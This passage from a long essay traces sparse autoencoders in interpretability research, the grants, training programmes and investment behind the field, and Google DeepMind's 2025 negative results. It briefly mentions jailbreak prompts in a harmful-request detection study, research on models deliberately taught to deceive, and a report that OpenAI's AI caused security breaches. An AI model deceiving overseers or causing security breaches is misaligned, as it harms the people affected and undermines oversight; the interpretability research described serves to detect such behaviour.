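An SAE could produce readable features even if the model never used them, because the text itself has patterns. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single word, and most of the others made no sense. But single-word features are easy to describe, so the shuffled model's features got a higher median score than the real model's in an automated test where a language model predicted each feature's activity.

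*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found broadly similar automated scores for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE reveals something about the model. Changing a feature and checking the model's output provides stronger evidence, because the SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the rest of the model uses them.

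Anthropic also tested whether the same features appear in different models by training a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point. For a typical feature in the first model, the closest match in the second had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both models were trained on the same text, though, which may explain some of this agreement.

Choosing the number of features is another problem. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters and one to digits. The team understood the third only after decoding the passages it responded to, which contained readable text. This was an impressive discovery because nobody had trained the SAE to detect hidden text. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more features for base64. This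 growth suggests that there may be no correct number of features, and that the size of the SAE partly determines what researchers find.

### Scaling up in 2024

Both papers studied models far weaker than commercial chatbots. Bricken and colleagues estimated how large an SAE would have to be for a larger model. If a feed-forward layer had 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many features as the layer has neurons would have a million features. It would need 20 billion weights for that one layer, because each feature needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder. They expected much of mechanistic interpretability to become a problem of engineering and scale, in which the leading AI companies had the most expertise.

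Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. The largest had about 34 million features, though around 65% were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team set this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

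A month later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI described an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features. They dropped the penalty and kept only the k highest readings for each token, setting the rest to zero. In the example with three features and k = 1, this gives (2, 0, 0), and there is no longer a penalty to lower the 2. Only 7% of the features were inactive. But when they ran GPT-4 with the SAE's version of its activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

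Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, covered far more of each model, with SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of freely downloadable language models, and for some layers of the 27-billion version. The team used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. By a rough calculation, a single graphics card of the type Cunningham and colleagues used would need about 30 years to do that much work.

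| Language model | Date | SAE features | Training data or computing power | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 410M | September 2023 | 1,024 in the main comparison | Up to 50 million lists of activations | Code |
| One-layer transformer | October 2023 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion lists of activations | A website for browsing the features |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | About 1, 4 and 34 million | – | A website for browsing some features |
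| GPT-4 | June 2024 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens | Code, and SAEs for GPT-2 |
| Gemma 2 | August 2024 | Over 30 million, in more than 400 SAEs | Over 20% of GPT-3's training computation | All the SAEs |

### What published SAEs made possible

The studies of Claude and GPT-4 showed that the method could run on commercial models, but outsiders could not repeat them without access to those models. Gemma Scope was much more useful to outsiders because they could use it without training anything themselves. A student can download the smallest Gemma 2 model and one of its SAEs, enter a sentence and get a list of the active features. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows the passages that activate each feature. The student can then set a feature to zero and see how the model's answer changes.

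People were sharing SAEs well before Gemma Scope. Neel Nanda, who by then worked outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment from *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model. He described the replication in a comment published with the original paper, and released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some rough training code. He also found that more than half of his features were very rarely active, and that almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. He could not work out what they responded to.

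Outsiders also used published SAEs to look for flaws. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma Scope and found that a feature for words beginning with "s" could fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature responded to it instead. Companies also adopted the method. The start-up Goodfire trained SAEs on Meta's model and, in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, credited the Conjecture report and the work of Cunningham and colleagues.

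The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites works that use SAEs to study reasoning and the differences between languages, to improve document search and to remove knowledge from models. A survey of SAEs will naturally cite papers that use them, so these examples show the range of uses researchers tried but are little evidence of how well SAEs worked.

### What was in short supply?

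The dates loosely fit the idea that SAEs drove growth. Conference papers on mechanistic interpretability rose most steeply in 2025, after researchers had been able to download SAEs for at least a year. But those papers cover all kinds of mechanistic work, so the total doesn't show how many depended on SAEs. Anthropic was also expanding its interpretability team during 2023 but published no major SAE results until that October, so the money was arriving before most outsiders had any reason to think the tool worked.

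Sparse coding is about 25 years older than its use on language models, but most of that gap came before transformers appeared in 2017. The 21 months between the paper by Yun and colleagues and the Conjecture report are a better test of whether the tool depended on an institution. A lack of computing power can't explain this delay if one graphics card was enough. The main change in between was the toy-model paper, which explained when superposition should occur and recommended dictionary learning as a way to deal with it. The paper contributed an idea rather than a tool, though Anthropic had paid the people who developed it.

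The strongest evidence that tools drove the growth is that a small outside group got similar results at almost the same time as a large laboratory. Anthropic's paper has 24 authors, and the outside group's has five. But the two groups did not work independently. Both were following up the toy-model paper, and Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of the Conjecture report before he became the main advocate of SAEs at Anthropic. Bricken and his colleagues credit Conjecture with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. Each group also thanked members of the other for comments on its paper. The discovery was more joint than independent, but it still shows that people outside Anthropic could contribute on equal terms.

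The outside group also had institutional help. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated the computing power through EleutherAI, and OpenAI paid for the use of its models. Smith had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and Robert Huben had one from Open Philanthropy, both funders concerned with AI risk. Cunningham had been through the MATS training programme. The computing for one SAE would have cost very little. The team mostly needed several months of people's time, which the grants and the programme provided. It still needed institutions, but small ones were enough because the tool was cheap.

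Making SAEs at larger scales required an institution. A grant like Smith's or Huben's would not have paid for Gemma Scope, and only a company with its own model could train an SAE on Claude or GPT-4. The institution was much less necessary for using the SAEs. Once Google DeepMind had published its own, other people could use them for almost nothing, much as cancer researchers could order DNA probes from a repository they could never have built themselves.

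Work on the method also continued without Conjecture, the company where it had started. When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge left, the original code stayed behind. Outsiders rebuilt it from the published description within six months of the first report, and Sharkey continued the research at Apollo Research, a new safety organisation. This was an easy test of whether the work could continue without its first institution, since the code was short and interest was growing. A much harder test came in 2025, when the Google DeepMind team that had published Gemma Scope turned away from SAEs.

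## Grants, training programmes and investors, 2021 to 2026

Charities began funding interpretability research outside the big laboratories more than a year before outside researchers trained their first sparse autoencoders in 2023. Training programmes expanded in 2023 and 2024, and venture capital followed. The order matters because money that arrived after a rise in research can't have caused it.

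### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for research on aligning AI systems built from large neural networks. Anyone, with or without a university post, could apply for up to $1 million over two years. Applicants had until 10 January 2022 to send in a project description of two to five pages.

Chris Olah wrote the part on interpretability, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability*. He divided safety problems into those that developers can foresee, which testing can catch, and those they can't foresee and so don't know to test for. Olah hoped that auditors would one day find unforeseen problems by reading a neural network, much as programmers find unexpected faults by reading code.

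He required projects to translate a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand, and he preferred a rigorous account of a small part to a loose account of the whole. Methods had to work on widely used networks, be able to find algorithms that nobody had anticipated, and not become exponentially harder to apply as models grew.

Olah acknowledged that this was far off. He estimated that researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons, and far less of any other network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, 3.5 million times as many.

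He recommended looking for new features and circuits as a low-risk "natural entry point" for beginners, because a careful person could expect to find something. More ambitious applicants could look for large-scale patterns that simplify a network. For example, many features in the early layers of vision models are rotated or resized copies of one another, and recognising this had cut the work by a factor of up to 50.

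Applicants could also tackle neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah gave the example of an auditor checking a model for bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, the auditor has found a problem. But if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, the connection might exist only because cars have wheels. As in *Zoom In*, he suggested "unfolding" such networks.

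Open Philanthropy was therefore offering to pay for the tool that the field lacked. But none of the recipients it later listed co-wrote either of the two 2023 papers that established sparse autoencoders for language models. Robert Huben, who co-wrote one of those papers, had an Open Philanthropy grant, but he isn't on the list for this call.

### One funder, several fields

The call also offered funding for three other research directions, on the same terms and at the same time, which allows a rough comparison. If the funder's money was enough to make a field grow quickly, all four should have grown.

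*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, published by Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives a total of $16,604,737 and an award date of April 2022. An older Open Philanthropy list with the same title gives $14,459,002. It includes four people with no institution listed, whom the later list omits. Together, the two lists name 28 recipients.

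| Research direction | What Open Philanthropy wanted | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Ways to understand the mechanisms inside neural networks | 8 |
| Human feedback | Ways to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge | 8 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe | 8 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Measurements of dangerous tendencies, and of how they change as models improve | 2 |
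| Other | – | 2 |

Neither list breaks the money down by direction. If each interpretability recipient got the average amount, together they received between $4 million and $5 million. Some probably got more than the average. Yonatan Belinkov is the only person on the final list who was not on Open Philanthropy's March 2024 version, and the total rose by about $905,000 between the two. If the whole increase was for him, his grant was close to the $1 million limit.

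A research student costs an American university perhaps $100,000 a year, including tuition and overheads. On that assumption, $4 million to $5 million would pay for 20 to 25 students for two years. That was a large number of students for a field whose best-known team, at Anthropic, had about seven members at the start of 2023.

Most of the academics already had posts, and at least some already worked on the subject. Belinkov, for instance, had co-written a 2018 survey of the NLP work. The grants paid for students and computing time, so their main effect was probably to enlarge existing groups.

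But human feedback and truthful AI had as many recipients as interpretability, so the call can't explain any lead that interpretability later gained over them. The number of grants was also a poor guide to what newcomers would choose. Only two recipients worked on measuring and forecasting risks. Yet about 15 months later, in the summer of 2023, a third of the final projects at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, according to the programme. These categories match the call's directions only loosely, and MATS is just one programme.

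Another weakness of the comparison is that the other two fields had commercial support independent of Open Philanthropy. Companies needed human feedback to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their customers wanted fewer false answers. In 2022, interpretability had hardly any commercial support outside the laboratories that studied it.

### Follow-up grants and public money

David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston shows how a first grant could lead to others. After supporting the group in April 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it $562,128 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records another $116,072 in September 2023 for Sam Marks's postdoctoral post in the group, and its *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* records a further two-year grant of $1,095,017. The three later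 grants total about $1.8 million.

Open Philanthropy gave Harvard $1 million over two years for research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. They planned to study how far language models form internal models of the person they are talking to and of themselves.

Government money arrived in May 2024, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) backed a project led by Bau to give researchers access to the insides of large models (Northeastern University, *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, 2024). The project, called the National Deep Inference Fabric, received $9 million, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. That is about five times the total of Open Philanthropy's three follow-up grants.

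The Fabric runs large models on shared computers and lets researchers send in their experiments. This helps researchers who can download a large model for free but lack the hardware to run it. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so running it requires at least ten graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few university groups can spare. In NSF's announcement, Bau described the Fabric as a "fully transparent" and cost-effective way to use the largest models.

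The software and the shared models are tools, but they work only while somebody pays for the computers. The NSF releases its money in stages. HigherGov, which tracks American government spending, shows the amount committed rising from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643, about two-thirds of the $9 million.

Bau's charitable funding began two years before the NSF award. It probably helped him build a group that could take on a national project, although the NSF had other reasons to be interested by 2024, when ChatGPT had been out for more than a year.

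The British government has since begun funding the field too. The UK's AI Security Institute announced 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, under a programme with £27 million in total funding. The programme supports alignment research in general, so only some of the money goes to interpretability.

### A first project in weeks

Beginners needed practical guidance as well as money. In a comment on Bergal and Beckstead's post, Evan Murphy said he was trying to reproduce some results from the Circuits thread. The code was public, in notebooks that anyone could run in a web browser, but finding them had taken him longer than expected, so he posted instructions to save others time.

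After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free software library that made it much easier to start doing mechanistic interpretability research. Anthropic's researchers already had an internal program for inspecting models, but people outside the company had nothing as convenient. TransformerLens can load GPT-2 and many other open models, and save or change any activation as the model processes a text.

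Suppose a programmer wants to use activation patching to find out how GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes 144 heads, and it runs on an ordinary laptop. She could proceed like this:

1. She runs the sentence through the model, and the library saves the output of every head.
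2. She runs a second version in which Bob gives the snack, so the right answer is now "Alice".
3. She repeats the second run 144 times, patching in the saved output of a different head each time, and records how far the prediction moves from "Alice" towards "Bob".
4. She ranks the heads by the size of this effect, and looks at which words the top few attend to.
5. She guesses what each of them does, and tests her guesses on new names and sentences.

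The first four steps need only a short program and could take an afternoon. The last might take a few weeks. OpenAI's team spent months on ten curve detectors, but it was inventing its methods as it went and checked its results far more thoroughly than a beginner would.

Nanda also wrote guides for beginners and published a list of 200 open problems, so newcomers no longer had to know the field well to find a worthwhile question. ARENA, a training course for programmers who want to work on AI safety, teaches them to build a transformer from scratch and then examine its internals with TransformerLens. It publishes its exercises online for anyone to use.

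TransformerLens is clearly a tool, and the ARENA course is an institution. The exercises are harder to classify, because an institution produced them but a student can work through them without ever contacting it. The list of problems belongs in a third category, closest to what Fujimura called doable problems, since a person with TransformerLens and a small model had a fair chance of solving each one.

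Anthropic deserves some credit for TransformerLens, because Nanda had learned there what such a library should do. But he didn't need to still work there to write it, and nobody needed Anthropic's permission to use it. The library is therefore mostly evidence that tools drove the field's growth.

### MATS and its mentors

MATS provides mentoring, which software can't. It pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some of the researchers then continue for another 6 to 12 months. The programme has grown quickly. MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors for that cohort, and MATS reports about 90 scholars and 40 mentors for the following summer.

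In the summer of 2023, 61% of scholars told MATS that at least half the value of the programme came from their mentor. Participants may not be good judges of this, and they hadn't done the same project alone. But their answer is plausible, because a beginner can use TransformerLens to find which attention heads matter, but not to find out whether her result is trivial or already published.

Interpretability's share of the MATS programme seems to have risen sharply around the end of 2023. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for a fifth of final projects in summer 2023. After the winter cohort, MATS announced that it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The two main papers on sparse autoencoders came out between the two cohorts, so the new tool may have attracted the extra applicants. The summer figure and the later announcement aren't fully comparable, though,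 because MATS may have meant interpretability of every kind.

The change could also have come from the organisers. Sixteen of the 20 mentors in the winter cohort were new, and mentors largely determine what their scholars study. A reader who works on AI policy argued in a comment on the MATS retrospective that a cohort's interests depend on the programme and how it selects people. On this view, MATS helped to create demand for interpretability as well as meeting existing demand.

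The plan to cut back looks like a useful test, because an institution was withdrawing some of its support. Conference papers on mechanistic interpretability nearly quadrupled in the following year, which would suggest that the field no longer depended on MATS. But a smaller share of a larger programme need not mean fewer people. If interpretability had made up 60% of the 63 winter fellows, that would be 38 people. In a cohort of 90, the share could fall to 42% and the number would still be 38. (These percentages are invented, because MATS gives no exact share for either cohort.)

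MATS was also too small to supply most of the field directly. Its two 2024 cohorts had about 153 people in total, across all areas of AI safety. Even if all of them had attended the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2025, they would have made up only about a quarter of its 600 or more attendees. The programme's influence could be larger than this share, because there were earlier cohorts and former scholars may have brought in others by teaching, hiring or publishing.

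Part of MATS's effect may have been to increase the number of papers rather than the amount of research. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, three-quarters of scholars told MATS that their publication record was still an obstacle to a career in alignment. Scholars in that position have a strong reason to submit whatever work they have to a workshop.

### Goodfire's investors

The largest sums came from investors, and much of this money went to Goodfire, a company started in San Francisco in 2024. It raised $7 million that year in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. In announcing the round, Goodfire relied on its founders' records and its plan to sell tools that would let programmers see inside a model and edit its behaviour. Tom McGrath, its chief scientist, had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Eric Ho, its chief executive, had built a recruiting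 company.

In a quotation for the announcement, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors at OpenAI, described a "critical gap" between interpretability research and its practical use. Anthropic had by then found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but neither Cammarata nor the founders cited a product that already depended on such features.

In April 2025, Goodfire raised another $50 million, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. This time the research was more prominent. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire credited its researchers with three of the field's most-cited papers and pioneering work on sparse autoencoders. It had also worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's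 chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

Amodei made the case at greater length in an essay the same month. He argued that researchers had to learn to interpret models before the models became too powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He also urged other companies and academics to put more effort into interpretability. Investors and executives expressed great confidence in the field in the same spring that Google DeepMind's team turned away from sparse autoencoders.

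Goodfire's third round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) also gives the amount and date. Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, finally included practical results. The company had used interpretability in training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. It had also examined a biological model built by the start-up Prima Mente and identified a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers (measurable signs of disease).

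These are the company's own claims, from a text meant to impress customers and recruits. Goodfire lists the Alzheimer's study under 28 January 2026, a week before the funding announcement, and the study on made-up answers under 11 February, a week after it. Investors usually take weeks or months to agree on a deal of this size, so although they may have seen the results in private, they can't have waited to see how other scientists received them.

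| Date | Who paid | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Interpretability grants from the 2021 call | $4–5 million (estimate) |
| November 2022 to 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Three follow-up grants for Bau's group | $1.8 million |
| May 2024 | NSF | National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million |
| 2024 | Lightspeed and others | Goodfire's first round | $7 million |
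| April 2025 | Menlo Ventures and others | Goodfire's second round | $50 million |
| February 2026 | B Capital and others | Goodfire's third round | $150 million |

Most of Goodfire's $207 million came too late to explain the growth up to 2025, though the total is more than twelve times what Open Philanthropy gave to all the research directions in its 2021 call. The number of mechanistic papers at the five big conferences rose most steeply in 2025. Four of the five had closed submissions for that year before Goodfire announced its $50 million, and the deadline for the fifth, NeurIPS, was only a few weeks later. Neither that investment nor Amodei's essay can have done much to produce those papers. The grants of 2022 to 2024, the training programmes, TransformerLens and published sparse autoencoders all came early enough to contribute.

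The prospect of industry jobs may help explain the jump in workshop submissions in 2026. By then Goodfire had been hiring for over a year, and students could see that interpretability might lead to a well-paid job.

### OpenAI's interest in 2026

After its AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the breaches had happened, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price would have been over four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

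The two companies did not agree on a sale. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic invested just $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, 2% of that round. Amodei's public support probably helped Goodfire more than Anthropic's money did.

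In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other outside evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse its models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement between the American government and six technology companies.

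According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was especially interested in the work of Cammarata, who had by then joined Goodfire. That autumn, Cammarata had published a 26,000-word post arguing that neural networks may be easier to understand than most researchers believe. Some AI researchers praised it and others were sceptical. OpenAI, which had once employed both Cammarata and Olah to study circuits, was now paying for access to related outside expertise.

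### Why people and companies chose interpretability

The people who paid for interpretability and the people who took it up may have had different motives. In October 2024, participants in a dispute on an AI safety forum offered several explanations, and the order of events helps to test them.

One commercial explanation is that AI companies may favour interpretability over other alignment research because understanding a model helps them build a better one. Critics of this idea replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to greatly improve what models could do, and that other methods, such as training on human feedback, were far more useful for that purpose. Supporters answered that interpretability's influence might be real but hard to trace. They said Olah's work, for example, had shaped the way many engineers thought about neural networks.

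Commercial value explains the early years poorly. OpenAI paid a team to study an image network that was already old, and Anthropic's team spent much of 2021 and 2022 on models too small to sell. Commercial value explains the investment in Goodfire much better, since its investors expected a return and by 2026 the company was offering customers better model training and fewer made-up answers. Most of the investors' money came after the jump in conference papers, so commercial value may explain the field's size in 2026 but not how it started.

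Another explanation is that interpretability is a safe career choice. Someone who spends a year taking apart language models learns skills that AI companies pay well for, even if they later leave alignment research. Some people in the dispute suggested that companies support such training because it supplies them with engineers. Others doubted that this was a significant motive for Google DeepMind, but thought it might play some part in junior hiring at Anthropic. People who already like engineering may also choose interpretability because it suits them.

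Career prospects probably mattered to newcomers, especially after ChatGPT increased the demand for engineers. But they can't be the whole reason newcomers chose interpretability, because building evaluations for language models teaches many of the same skills. In the summer of 2023, more MATS projects were on evaluations and demonstrations than on interpretability.

Several people thought interpretability appealed simply because its projects are well defined and give quick feedback. A researcher can change an activation, see the result in seconds and try again. Much other alignment research deals with systems that don't exist yet, so a researcher can work on it for a year without knowing whether the work is any good. Interpretability also seems less strange to academics who have not thought much about risks from advanced AI.

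This explanation fits the timing of the growth best, but only if it includes the tools. Olah had already described circuits as a low-risk starting point in 2021, when studying a single family of neurons could still take months and a beginner might struggle to find the code. Most people could get quick feedback only once they had better software and small language models that they could study at home. The explanation therefore supports the view that tools drove the growth, even though its proponents were describing the nature of the problems. Grants and mentors then gave people the time and guidance to use the tools.

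A problem that gives quick feedback isn't necessarily important. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained in 2023 that interpretability was drawing attention away from other approaches to AI safety, and some people in the 2024 dispute compared the field to a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The organisers of MATS evidently shared some of this concern when they decided to reduce interpretability's share. Open Philanthropy spread its 2022 grants more evenly, with as many recipients in human feedback and in truthful AI as in interpretability. The concentration Segerie objected to therefore seems to have come less from that funder than from what researchers and their mentors chose to do next.

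## Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, and what followed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and released more than 400 of them. In March 2025 it announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, after linear probes, simple classifiers that academics had used for years, outperformed SAEs on a practical task. The team continued with other research, and investors would soon put more money into the field than ever before. If SAEs were sustaining interpretability's growth, that growth should have slowed when they lost favor, whereas if institutions were sustaining it, researchers should have changed methods and stayed in the field.

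### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so the team could not check an SAE's features against them. Instead, it looked for a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in interpretability. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible.

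The task was to detect when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The team also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contains. It trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, which used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

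The team expected the SAE-based classifiers to handle unfamiliar prompts better than linear probes. A linear probe uses every number in the model's activations, so it can rely on accidental patterns in its training data, such as harmful prompts often ending with a bracket. The SAE-based classifiers used only the strengths of one or a few meaningful features, such as "danger" or "violence", which should have given them less opportunity to rely on such patterns.

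Instead, the linear probe outperformed the SAE-based classifiers. The team measured each classifier's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE-based classifier did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training the SAEs on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

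To find out whether the SAEs were losing information, the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The probe's score barely fell on familiar prompts but dropped by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was evidently discarding information that the probe had used. A probe scoring 0.999 puts about one pair of prompts in a thousand in the wrong order, and after a drop of 0.048 it gets about one pair in twenty wrong.

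Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAEs had done worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have difficulty. Their SAEs may also have missed the right concepts, or learned accidental and meaningful patterns equally well. They became less sure that an ideal SAE should do better in such a comparison. The result is therefore evidence against SAEs as a practical tool, but weaker evidence on whether their features are real.

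The team would not have changed course because of this experiment alone, and also cited poor results elsewhere on classification, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field was probably "somewhat over invested" in them. They did not call SAEs useless, and they still wanted other researchers to work on the known flaws. They themselves planned to compare models before and after training, study models that researchers had deliberately taught to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

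### A test on 113 datasets

The result of one experiment on one task could have been due to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The study is only partly independent of the DeepMind work, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both. But its lead authors were at MIT, and they repeated the main experiments on a second model, from Meta.

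The researchers looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to help. They gave the classifiers very few examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled some of the training data, or changed the kind of text between training and testing. They also had to guard against false wins, because trying dozens of SAEs on 113 datasets and reporting the best test scores will produce some by chance.

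Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before she sees the final test. In an invented example, the best of her five ordinary classifiers scores 0.90 on her practice data and an SAE-based classifier scores 0.91, so she picks the SAE-based one. On the final test it scores 0.88, and the ordinary one would have scored 0.89, so having the SAE available lowered her score by 0.01. With plenty of clean data, SAE-based classifiers scored best on the practice data for 14 of the 113 datasets, yet adding them to the toolkit slightly lowered the average final score. They brought no meaningful average gain when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. Practice scores could not guide the choice when labels were wrong or the text changed, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE-based classifier directly with an ordinary one. The SAE-based classifier did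 no better with wrong labels and often did worse on changed text.

In one failure, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so the SAE had learned something narrower than the feature's label suggested.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs on one dataset, using features from the whole prompt and not just its last word. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the advantage. SAEs outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last word, and on 19.6% when only the SAEs used the whole prompt. Most of that gain disappeared when the ordinary probes also got a good way to combine information from the whole prompt, which cut the figure to 8.7%. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work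 on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results repeatedly misled them until they found a stronger baseline.

The researchers also tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better in this practical use, but the trend was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Steering a model towards 500 concepts

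A Stanford group, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), ran a more independent test. *AxBench* compared methods on both classification and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it brings a chosen concept into its answers. The group took 500 concept descriptions for each setting from the published labels of Google DeepMind's SAEs, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept.

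Another language model judged the steered answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the researchers combined the points like this:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 1.2. If any of the three is 0, the whole score is 0, so an answer that talks at length about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores 0. The table shows averages over two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers in each.

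| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
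| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Counting words did much better than SAEs at detection, but most of the SAEs' deficit came from their labels. Wu and colleagues at Stanford acknowledge that a language model wrote the labels and that many were shallow. When they instead used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Better detection did not lead to better steering, though. Linear probes were worse than SAEs at steering, despite beating them at detection. SAEs also lost to an ordinary prompt at steering, a result not explained by the researchers' interest in promoting their own new steering method.

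More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that the test had treated SAEs unfairly. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labeled "baseball". They then steered the larger Gemma 2 model with the features that best matched their tags. The SAEs performed about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, but prompting was still better.

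This correction is fair but limited. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from SAEs with about 131,000 features, so they showed that some features steer a model's behaviour well, but not that a typical feature does. They also describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful for research than for products.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

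Defenders of SAEs have a better argument if they accept the scores and say that the tests measured SAEs at a job for which other tools exist. A linear probe can find only what a researcher has already thought of and labelled, but an SAE produces its features without labels, so it may reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

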